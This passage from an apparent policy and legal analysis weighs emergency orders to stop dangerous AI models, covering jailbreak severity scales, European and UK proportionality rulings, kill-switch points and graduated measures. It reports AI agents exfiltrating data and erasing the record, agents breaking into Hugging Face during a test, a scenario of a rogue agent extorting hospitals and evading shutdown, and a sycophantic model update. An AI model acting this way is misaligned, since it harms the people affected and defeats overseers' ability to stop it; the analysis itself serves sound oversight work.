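If each developer compares its new model with its competitors' latest, each release may add only a little danger while the total grows a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question. A small capability gain over competing models is a good argument against singling out one model, but it does not show that the capability is harmless. If all leading models have reached a level that is too dangerous, the authority needs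 a measure that covers all of them.

Capability gain is of little use for judging a system that does harm on its own. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, it hardly matters that another agent could have done the same. The log of what the agent did is better evidence. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 6, based on the worst action the agent took. An agent that refuses a malicious instruction stays at level 0, and one that sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it reaches level 6. On the AgentDojo benchmark, one defence that seemed to stop every attack still let through an action outside the agent's permitted scope. A panel of language models mostly gave the same grades as the scale's fixed rules, but the models all had trouble grading chains of actions that grow steadily worse, so an investigator should not rely on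 such a panel alone.

### Rating a jailbreak

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks. It was drafting the criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The table applies them to the hospital case, using some invented test results.

| Criterion | What it measures | The hospital case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Three other public models find the flaw, but none can write working attack code | Fairly high |
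| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works for | It works on this product and two similar ones | Fairly low |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack | It works on the first or second try | High |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | One researcher knows it and has kept it confidential | Zero |

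A single new fact can change a rating. If one of the three other models turns out to write the same code, the capability gain falls to zero, and under Anthropic's rules the scoring stops there. If the researcher posts the prompt online, discoverability rises from zero to the maximum. A rating should therefore carry a date, and an official should recheck it before relying on it.

In a later draft, Anthropic turned the criteria into a scale of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, and may then raise that level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single severe output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known jailbreaks.

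These rules suit a developer deciding which finding to fix first, because overrating a jailbreak wastes only some engineers' time. They are less suitable for a government deciding whether to withdraw a model, because the level can err upwards by design. Since the scores are added together, breadth, ease and publicity can also make up for a small capability gain, even though a small gain limits how much harm a withdrawal can prevent. The scale also does not link any level to a government measure. Anthropic commits to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, but a CJS-4 rating would not by itself justify withdrawing a model from everyone.

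Critics also object that Anthropic's criteria leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and has a similar gap. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, US federal agencies for years set their repair deadlines by CVSS scores, although the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced this approach with one that includes these factors.

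Resilient Cyber also objects that the framework belongs to the companies whose models it assesses. It would prefer an independent body to take over the work, such as OWASP, a non-profit software-security organisation that is developing a broader AI scoring system. The conflict of interest is real, especially for the capability gain criterion, because a developer can lower its score by choosing a generous set of comparison tools. But outsiders can repeat the comparison, so a biased score is easiest to expose on this criterion.

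So far the framework has stayed within the industry. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed another CVSS-like system in November 2026, which rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum represents more companies than Anthropic does, but they are still AI developers.

The same fact can raise a jailbreak's score on one scale and lower it on another. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, gives a higher score to a technique that works on models from many companies. On Anthropic's scale, this may lower the score, because an attacker who can get the output elsewhere gains less from this model. 0DIN's approach is more useful for deciding whether the whole industry has a problem, and Anthropic's for deciding whether to stop one model.

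### What courts require when the evidence is thin

European courts have ruled before on urgent bans imposed under scientific uncertainty. On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE, or "mad cow disease". A week later, when nobody knew how many people would die, the European Commission banned all exports of British cattle, beef and products made from them to any country.

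In *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), the European Court of Justice upheld the ban as proportionate. With so much uncertainty, the Commission did not have to wait until it knew how real and serious the danger was, but it did have more than a suspicion. According to the legal database Lexploria's summary of a parallel case, the Commission had examined Britain's own measures and consulted two veterinary committees, and its main purpose was not to calm the public.

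A later case set a minimum standard of evidence. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. The manufacturer sued, but the Court of First Instance upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002). In the central passages, quoted in the article *Precautionary Principle*, the court held that an authority does not need conclusive evidence but may not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The authority must first assess how probable the harm is and how serious it would be. The court also allowed the Council to go against the Community's own expert committee on animal nutrition, because the institutions had given scientific reasons of comparable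 quality.

Both rulings apply the precautionary principle, under which an authority may act against a serious risk before scientists have established whether it is real. In the hospital case, a working demonstration that a second tester has repeated and compared with other models would probably meet the Pfizer minimum, but a general warning that models this capable could enable cyberattacks would not. The comparison with food safety has limits, because a court may be less willing to defer to an authority when nobody has yet fallen ill or lost anything.

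The European Commission's *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000) lists six conditions for precautionary measures. They should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with measures already taken in similar situations. They should also be based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, be open to review as new scientific data arrive, and assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

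The conditions on discrimination and consistency make capability gain legally relevant. If three rival models can write the same attack code, an order against only one of them treats similar cases differently, and the authority will need a reason. An official in a hurry is most likely to forget the last condition. An emergency order should name who will run which test, and by when.

The AI Act combines precaution with proportionality. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann sees precaution in the Act's outright bans, such as the one on social scoring, and proportionality in its graded duties for everything else. He points out that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy.

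### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. EU pesticide law places it on the manufacturer, who must show that a substance is safe before it can be approved for sale. AI models generally need no such approval, so an authority that wants to stop one has to show that it is dangerous.

The standard of proof determines how strong the authority's case must be, and is easy to misapply to predictions. Canadian courts, for example, ask for proof on the balance of probabilities, meaning that something is more likely than not. The authority should have to prove to this standard the facts that create the risk: that the jailbreak works, that the code runs, and that hospitals use the software. It should not have to prove that an attack on hospitals is more likely than not, because then no government could guard against a disaster with a 5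 per cent chance of happening. Once it has proved the facts, it can argue that even a small chance of the harm is too much.

Once an order is in force, much of the burden shifts in practice to the developer. A company that asks an EU court to suspend a measure must show urgency and serious, irreparable damage, and the court weighs all the interests involved, according to Lexploria's summary of a court order on animal-disease rules. A short measure may end before a developer can meet these conditions. The authority's care before it acts therefore matters more than the burden of proof in court.

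### Who should supply the evidence

The developer knows its model best and can test it fastest, but it earns money while the model runs. Its evidence is therefore most convincing when it goes against the developer's interest. An official should normally believe a developer's report that its model is dangerous, but someone else should repeat the test if the developer reports that the model is harmless.

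A competitor has an incentive to exaggerate a system's dangers. The jailbreak report that led to the June order came from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and also develops its own. Such a report still deserves attention, because rivals have the skill and motivation to find real faults. But an official should ask for the exact prompts and outputs, and have someone without a stake in the result reproduce them.

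Government testers seem the natural choice. In the United States, they work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. A statement from CAISI itself would be better evidence. Government testers can also come under pressure when another part of their department has issued the order.

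Independent organisations can fill some of the gap. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, while bypassing the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. A ranking like this, prepared before an emergency and under identical conditions, gives officials a comparison that was not designed to favour one side of the current dispute.

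Outside researchers can contribute only if developers listen to them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that how well developers handle reports seems to depend more on external pressure than on the severity of the risk. After the June order, Anthropic opened a programme that lets anyone submit reports without signing a confidentiality agreement and allows researchers to warn other affected companies. But it covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, not jailbreaks that elicit help with biological weapons, for example.

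Secrecy makes all this harder. Publishing a working jailbreak gives it to attackers, so there is good reason to keep it secret, though it can still be shared in confidence with the developer and at least one independent tester. That reason does not apply to the criteria a government uses to judge a model. Yet in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI and decided not to release it publicly, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A government worried that developers would train their models to pass published tests could publish the criteria and keep the individual test questions secret.

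### How much testing an authority may demand

Testing is also a burden, because it takes money and computing power and may require access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupt the service. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office but write in a personal capacity, apply the proportionality test to this testing too.

A suitable evaluation is informative enough about the risk. It reflects real conditions, can detect meaningful differences in performance, measures something relevant to the feared harm, and follows sound measurement practice. An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome one would be at least as informative. When balancing, the authority considers how risky the model appears, how large the provider is, and how far the provider caused its own difficulties. A company that barely tested a model before releasing it therefore has a weak complaint about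 urgent tests.

They recommend starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. In their cybersecurity example, a regulator might start with HonestCyberEval. If there are signs of higher risk, it could require BountyBench, which is closer to human experts' working conditions but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the most reliable statistics, but appears to need the most resources.

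Mougan and colleagues wrote about routine evaluation, but the sequence of tests also works in an emergency because the cheap test is also the fast one. If the system fails that test, the result can expose a false alarm within hours. If it succeeds, the official has to decide whether to act before the slower tests finish. Mougan and colleagues give considerable weight to continuing until evaluators are adequately confident, but they leave open how much information is enough and say that the choice ultimately requires a value judgement.

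### When waiting is itself dangerous

Some harms could happen before any of these steps can be completed. An attacker with the right help might need only days to disable a power grid or release a pathogen, and the resulting deaths would be irreversible. If an authority waits for a second tester to confirm the danger, it may be too late to prevent the attack.

This is a strong argument against demanding certainty, and the court accepted it in the BSE ruling, but it does not justify acting without evidence. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe involving a capable model, so if imagination were enough, an authority could stop any model at any time. When the possible harm is very severe, the authority can show a lower probability, but it still needs a plausible explanation of how this model could cause that harm. Withdrawing a system can also do sudden and permanent damage, for instance to patients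 whose hospital depends on it.

A better way to deal with speed is to match the proof to the measure. A short, narrow measure does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake, so it needs less evidence than a long, broad one. An official might use a scale like this:

| Measure | Evidence that would normally be enough |
|---|---|
| Blocking one account or one jailbreak technique for a few days | A credible report with a demonstration that the developer can repeat |
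| Switching off one capability for everyone for up to a week | Confirmation by a second tester, and a comparison in which other available models do clearly worse |
| Full withdrawal for a few days | The same, plus a plausible route to severe harm and a reason to think attackers have the technique or could soon find it |
| Full withdrawal with no end date | A full risk assessment with independent tests and the developer's reply |

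An official who faces a credible threat of mass deaths within days could reasonably order a broader measure before having all the evidence for it. Completing the missing checks then becomes the most urgent task.

The approach has two weaknesses. First, a measure can affect more people than its wording suggests, as when an order about foreign nationals cut off every user of two models. The official should therefore choose the row by the measure's likely effect. Second, short measures tend to be extended. The ban on British beef was meant to be temporary, but it stopped exports from Great Britain for more than three years, until August 1999. Each extension of an emergency measure should have to meet the standard for its new total length, so that an authority cannot keep a model offline for months on the evidence that justified the first three days.

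## Suitability: would the measure reduce the danger?

To judge whether a measure is suitable, an official compares the danger with the system running to the danger with it stopped. If there is no difference, the measure is unsuitable, however strong the evidence that the system is dangerous. In the hospital case, withdrawing the model that writes attack code makes the hospitals safer only if criminals cannot easily get the code some other way.

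Courts ask little at this step, so a measure that only reduces or delays the danger normally passes. An official should still estimate how much danger it removes, because that is the most that can count as its benefit in the later balancing. Withdrawing the model for three days may protect the hospitals well if the software's maker will finish a fix in that time, but it achieves very little if no fix is coming.

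### How the danger can outlast the measure

*Published weights.* In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (July 2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warn that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very challenging once the public or malicious actors have its weights. Most of the remedies they list, such as securing the weights and limiting open release, have to be in place before that happens. They also list models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous tasks, but they judged that neither yet had a working prototype.

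An order against a model that is already public can still have some effect. Perez describes a British privacy case, *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016), in which the Supreme Court kept an injunction in place although the story was already available abroad and online, because further publication would cause further distress. Similarly, making hosting companies delete a dangerous model keeps it from people who have not yet downloaded it. This helps if the danger comes from many casual criminals, but it hardly helps against one organised group that already has a copy.

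*Copies elsewhere.* A model can be running in several places even if its developer never published it, for example because the developer licensed it to a business customer. An order to one company does not affect copies that others hold, so an official who orders a withdrawal should ask the developer who else runs the model. An order can also fail because it covers the wrong thing. Perez gives the example of Everalbum, which trained a face-recognition model on its users' photographs without proper consent. Destroying the photographs would have left the model intact, so the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to delete the model too. Outsiders cannot easily confirm such a deletion, and the Commission relied on the company's sworn statement.

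Attackers, like other users, can move to another model if they lose access to one. The capability gain shows how much ability they lose by moving, but the comparison should also include safeguards. A rival model that could write the same attack code but reliably refuses to do so does not give a criminal a substitute. In FAR.AI's tests, safeguards differed greatly between leading models.

If an agent on another firm's machines sends each request to a hosted model, the developer can halt the agent's planning by withdrawing that model, but this has no effect if the firm runs the agent on its own copy. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the related point that very capable systems run across many computers, so they cannot be shut down from a single point.

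A full withdrawal also takes the model away from people who use it for protection. The June 2026 order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had supplied only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, with some safeguards lifted. Defenders may also be slower than attackers to replace a lost tool. A hospital's security team may need weeks to get a new one approved, while a criminal gang can switch the same day. In that case, the withdrawal increases the danger and fails the suitability test.

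Sometimes no available way of stopping an AI system will reduce the danger much. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control of a system would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. When it would be impossible, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, to limit what an AI system could attack. An official who finds that stopping the model would not protect the hospitals should likewise get their vulnerable software fixed or disconnected.

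### What each point of intervention reaches

Feldgoise and colleagues sort possible kill switches by level, from chips and buildings to the software and networks through which a system acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control over the switch. This may not be the firm that developed or owns the technology. They advise officials to find out where the incident originates, who owns the right switch and how to contact that owner. The table compares six points of intervention. Its times are rough and, except in the last row, assume that the owner cooperates.

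| Point of intervention | What it stops | How fast | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | One customer's use of a hosted model | Minutes, once the provider has identified the account | That customer's legitimate work |
| Model | The model on every server the developer controls | Minutes to hours | All lawful uses and the products built on the model |
| Provider's interface | Outside customers' use through the API | Minutes to hours | Other models, if the provider closes the whole interface |
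| Cloud compute | Whatever runs on the rented machines, including a customer's own copy | Minutes, once someone has found the machines | The customer's other software on those machines |
| Data centre | Everything in the building | Minutes to hours | The work of every other tenant |
| Electricity | The supply from the grid, but not necessarily the computers | No fast lawful route in the United States | Every other tenant's supply from the grid |

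Closing an account is suitable when one known customer is misusing a model. It does little if the misuse relies on a jailbreak that many people have, and the provider then has to change or withdraw the model.

Withdrawing a model and closing its interface look the same to customers, but closing the interface leaves the model running inside the company, which matters if the danger arises there. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test, so cutting off the company's customers would not have stopped them.

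A cloud company can stop a copy of a model that the developer cannot reach, but someone has to find the copy first. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Barnett and colleagues judged that authorities already had the technology to track chip shipments and inspect data centres. There were still no working prototypes of chips that securely report their own location.

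They also gave the controls themselves mixed ratings. They judged that data-centre controls, such as switches that turn off chips, were technically ready in 2025, but that restrictions relying on special chip features or software were not. They expect shutting down a dangerous system to be relatively straightforward if it is running only in data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could shut it down at all once it has spread widely across personal computers.

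These judgements are about technology, but a technically simple measure can still be slow if a firm refuses to carry it out. If the firm is willing, automation can save time. According to Axios, OpenAI rebuilt its response system after the Hugging Face incident and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic shutdown may stop an agent before a human has read the alert, but it acts just as quickly on a false alarm.

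### Cutting the electricity

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could both quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

Their scenario is a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They leave aside threats to civilisation, where officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, where many firms rent space for computers. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer has no operational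 control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

The white paper sets out six steps, and cutting grid power comes last because it is the costliest and least precise. The first five are monitoring, voluntary disconnection from the network, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data-centre operator, and compelled disconnection from the network. Compelled disconnection is difficult because authorities would have to reach many private network companies under laws that are untested or ill-suited. A power cut becomes relevant when the firms in charge will not or cannot act, or when people cannot agree quickly enough that the system is out of control.

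Colgan and colleagues identify five problems that could undermine an order to cut the power. These include the difficulty of finding where the agent is physically running, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not stop any of its computers, because data centres are built to survive a power cut. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that the Energy Department told East Coast data centres in July to run on their generators so that residents could use more grid power for air conditioning. Generators eventually run out of fuel, but an emergency measure is supposed to work sooner than that.

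The law adds further delay. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that US electricity rules have no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility in an emergency, or for dealing with a building whose computers endanger people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent could be running somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work against any agent that can move before officials detect it and issue an order.

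Even if Congress removed the legal delay, a data centre could still run on its backup generators. To be sure of stopping the computers, an authority would have to order the data-centre operator to switch off the backup supply too, and an operator willing to do that could shut down the machines itself. The operator is therefore a better target for an order than the electricity company. Colgan and colleagues likewise call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop" and think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if private firms do not act voluntarily.

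They also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold would probably exclude the mid-sized firm in the scenario. The Act might cover the developer, but the developer could not stop the agent.

### How harmful systems have been stopped in practice

There is little evidence about which measures stop AI systems in practice, and the largest study is by Perez. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms that a non-profit maintains. He developed his classification rules on 80 of its 1,480 incidents, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classify the rest independently of each other. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would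 have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements under a procedure he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

The system was stopped in only 241 of the remaining 1,213 incidents. Companies chose to stop it themselves in 76 of these cases, agencies or governments ordered the stop in 58, and courts ordered it in 41. In 2016, for example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after it began producing racist output, and in 2022 a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Platforms and cloud providers cut off the system in another 34 cases, and a technical cut-off inside the system worked in only 32.

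Perez found no incident in which stopping the system would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system, somebody could have. In the other 632, either the legal authority or the technology was missing, and which one depended heavily on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
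| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

An order would therefore have had a working mechanism to act on for most economic harms, but often not for physical ones. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, and Perez classes what was missing as technology that could have detected the danger in time. Robots and vehicles account for fewer than half of these 51 technical gaps. Chatbots account for 18, mostly in cases of self-harm or harmful medical advice.

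The figures are less precise than they look. The two models' codings of what had stopped the system matched in 80 per cent of the retained incidents, but their codings of whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the codings had matched, and changed the coding in five. There is no measure of agreement for the split between legal and technical gaps, and that split also depends on how he classed deepfakes.

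What counts as a stop is also debatable. Under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count. Perez recorded no stop when the mall took its robots out of service within days, but he did record one when Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after a car had killed a pedestrian. Many emergency interventions will resemble these cases, because officials often act after one harm to prevent the next.

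The main limitation for judging suitability is that Perez measured whether something interrupted a system, not whether the danger fell afterwards. If a company withdraws a tool for making deepfakes and its users move to a competitor, the study can count that as a stop even if just as many people are harmed. His figures show who has managed to stop AI systems, but not how often stopping one made people safer.

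### Bank Mellat: shutting out one bank among many

The UK Supreme Court considered the problem of substitution in a case about Iran's nuclear programme. On 9 October 2009 the Treasury ordered everyone in the British financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a major Iranian commercial bank, and with an Iranian shipping line. It acted under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, which also allowed milder measures, such as closer checks on transactions and regular reports. The Act required any measure to be proportionate to the risk that nuclear proliferation posed to the UK's interests.

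The order shut the bank out of the British financial market, as the Treasury intended. According to the judgment, *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the bank had issued letters of credit (guarantees of payment used in trade) worth about $11 billion in the year to March 2009, about a quarter of them for business through the United Kingdom. The bank estimated that it lost about $25 million in revenue a year. It also could not draw on €183 million that it had deposited with its part-owned subsidiary in London.

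The bank had served two organisations involved in the weapons programmes, but the trial judge found that it had done so unknowingly and despite conscientious procedures to prevent it. The High Court and the Court of Appeal still upheld the order. The Supreme Court struck it down in June 2013, by five votes to four on the substance and six to three on the procedure.

Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, accepted that nuclear proliferation was serious enough to justify "a precautionary approach", as UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court* (2013) reports. Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* quotes him as unwilling to say that the order had "no rational connection" with its aim. Shutting out one bank might have hindered the weapons programmes a little.

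The majority objected that the Treasury had singled out one bank. Any international bank can unknowingly serve a weapons programme, and comparable banks that kept their access to the British market posed the same risk. The court's press summary, *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013), calls the choice arbitrary, irrational and disproportionate to any contribution it could make to the objective. The Treasury had also defended the order in court on different grounds from the ones ministers had given Parliament.

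The four dissenting judges would have given the Treasury more latitude. They thought that it had good reasons for not involving all the other Iranian banks and that its choice was not arbitrary. Because the vote was so close, the case does not establish that an authority must act against everyone or no one. The majority and the dissenters both asked whether the government had a good reason for treating one bank differently, but they reached different answers.

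On procedure, the majority held that the Treasury should have given the bank a chance to respond before making the order. Fairness normally requires this when a government targets a particular person or company, unless a statute excludes it or consultation would be impractical or defeat the measure's purpose. Neither exception applied, because the bank could rearrange its affairs just as easily after the order as before it.

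### Singling out one AI provider

An order against one AI provider resembles the order against Bank Mellat if the danger is common to all leading models. Suppose that, in the hospital case, three competing models would write the same attack code and their safeguards are no harder to get past. Withdrawing only the model named in the order would delay the criminals briefly, until they switched to another, while its provider would lose its business for as long as the order lasted. The authority could say that it chose this model because it had received a report about it, but that gives no reason to think that withdrawing the model would protect the hospitals.

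This is why Anthropic's reply to the June 2026 order, that other public models had comparable capabilities, was a legal argument as well as a technical one. The argument would be stronger in Britain than in the United States, but even a British court would require proof that an attacker could get equally useful help from the other models with similar effort.

The ruling also suggests a reason to consult the provider, even if only for an hour. The provider of a hosted model usually knows which competing models have similar abilities and which customers use its model for defence, so it can help the official judge whether the measure will work. Consultation may be wrong if the delay would let an attack proceed or if the authority suspects the provider.

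An authority that has arbitrarily singled out one provider can correct the inequality by lifting the order or by extending it to the others. Extending it makes the measure more effective, because attackers have fewer models to switch to, but it also takes those models away from hospitals, businesses and defenders. The authority therefore cannot assume that an order against all four models is proportionate just because an order against one would be arbitrary.

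There are several good reasons to act against one provider first:

- Its model is different. It may have a large capability gain, or its safeguards may be much easier to get past than those of its competitors.
- Attackers are already using it. Even if they could switch, rebuilding their methods around another model might take days, and the hospitals could use those days to install a fix.
- The system itself is doing the harm, for example by deleting records, so stopping it helps even if other systems could do the same.
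- The authority has evidence about one model and is still testing the others. It can stop the first for two days and state in the order when the other results are due.

The last reason is the easiest to abuse, because an authority can always promise to deal with the competitors later. The promise is more credible if the order names the models being tested and commits the authority to act consistently on the results. If the competitors prove equally dangerous and the authority still does nothing about them, it no longer has a reason to keep the first model offline.

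## Necessity: is there a less restrictive measure?

A measure that reduces the danger may still be more restrictive than it needs to be. In the hospital case, a filter that blocks requests about the one vulnerable product would let everyone else keep working, and it might protect the hospitals just as well as withdrawing the model. If so, withdrawal fails the necessity test.

### Comparing the alternatives

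An official can answer the necessity question in four steps:

1. List every measure that could serve the aim, including measures that somebody else would have to carry out.
2. Estimate how much of the danger each would remove and how long it would take to work.
3. Strike out those that would do too little or come too late.
4. Choose the least harmful of the rest.

Suppose the maker of the hospitals' software expects to finish a fix in ten days, only one researcher knows the dangerous prompt, and nobody has misused it yet. Suspending accounts would achieve nothing, because no customer has done anything wrong. Limiting how often people can use the model would not help either, because the prompt works on the first or second try. Restricting the model to vetted users would work, but this provider has never vetted anyone and would need weeks to start.

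Three measures remain: a filter, which the provider can have ready tomorrow; switching off the function that writes attack code, which takes an hour; and full withdrawal. The filter does the least harm, and the official can wait a day for it as long as the researcher keeps the prompt secret. If the prompt were already online, the official should have the function switched off tonight and replace that measure with the filter tomorrow. A measure can therefore be necessary for only a few hours, and the official should state in the order what will replace it and when.

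Officials can easily get the first step wrong by listing only measures they have the power to order. For example, the hospitals could disconnect the vulnerable software for ten days, which might do more good than anything done to the model. The provider will also know of options that an outsider would miss. Two weak measures may be enough together, so the list should include combinations.

In the last step, the official should count the harm to everyone, because a measure can be milder for the provider but worse for others. Checking every user's identity, for instance, keeps the service running but makes millions of people hand over documents.

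### The range of graduated measures

Graduated measures run from a private warning to full withdrawal. Almost all of them depend on something that the provider built before the emergency.

| Measure | What happens | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Private disclosure with a deadline | The authority tells the provider about the fault in confidence and sets a time to fix it | A secure contact and staff with authority to act |
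| Suspending accounts | The provider cuts off customers who misuse the model | Logs that link activity to accounts, and checks that keep banned customers out |
| Extra filtering | The provider blocks risky requests or answers | Screening software that it can retrain and test within days |
| Disabling one function | The provider switches off, say, image editing or running code | A separate switch for each function |
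| Slowing use | The provider caps requests per customer or the length of an agent's task | Limits for each account, and a way to spot one person using many |
| Restricting access to vetted users | Only approved people or institutions keep the model | Identity checks and an approved list |
| Returning to an earlier model | An older version answers instead | A stored and tested older version, and servers to run it |
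| Full withdrawal | Nobody can use the model | A rehearsed shutdown, and fallback plans for critical customers |

Companies have used most of these less restrictive measures. In February 2023 Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation after longer ones had produced threatening and bizarre replies. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people because it was producing historically false ones, but left the rest of the service running. In 2025 Anthropic found hackers using its coding tool for espionage and, over about ten days, closed their accounts as it identified them.

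Restoring an earlier model can take time. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with nearly anything they said. The company first changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. It then restored the previous version, which took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. A quick partial remedy followed by a slower, fuller one is often the best plan in an emergency too.

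The table gives the usual order of severity, but it will not suit every case. Returning to an earlier model affects every user, though most will hardly notice. Restricting access to a hundred vetted institutions withdraws the model from everyone else. The official should rank the measures by the harm they would do in the case at hand.

The idea of preparing such a range in advance comes largely from *Deployment Corrections* (2023), in which O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy adapted incident response from cybersecurity to AI models. Their toolkit included restricting particular users, limiting how often a model can be used, restricting its capabilities and the kinds of use allowed, and shutting it down. They urged developers to keep control over access to their models, maintain teams and plans for corrections, and warn business customers that corrections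 might happen. They excluded open-weight models, on which most of these restrictions can't be enforced.

They also wanted developers, standards bodies and regulators to agree on an industry-wide approach. Progress on that has been slower. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish what they would do if a model crossed a risk threshold, but each wrote its own plan. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider a graduated framework when making rules. Perez found that none of the forty instruments he surveyed gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

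*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, which Maldonado wrote after the order of June 2026, proposes a sequence of steps for hosted models. The government would first disclose a jailbreak to the company in confidence and give it a set time to repair its safeguards. If that failed, the company would put the dangerous behaviour behind extra safeguards or limit who could use its most capable models. Maldonado would skip these steps only for a credible risk of catastrophic harm. As proof that narrower options existed, she cites the settlement, under which Mythos 5 returned to roughly 100 vetted US institutions. But that arrangement took more than two weeks to negotiate, so it does not show that anyone could have set it up on the first evening.

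If a provider cannot disable one function separately, withdrawing the whole model may be the mildest measure that works, and users then lose the other functions too because the provider was unprepared. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at each point where someone could halt it. A duty to maintain the capacity for *partial* stops matters just as much for necessity, because without it the broadest measure will keep passing the test.

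### When the milder measure is slightly weaker

The strict form of the necessity test counts only equally effective alternatives, which is a problem because a drastic measure nearly always achieves a little more. Withdrawing a model, for example, blocks the occasional dangerous request that a filter may let through. Under the strict test, the filter is therefore not an alternative, and the official may disregard it at this step even if it would give almost the same protection without cutting off millions of users.

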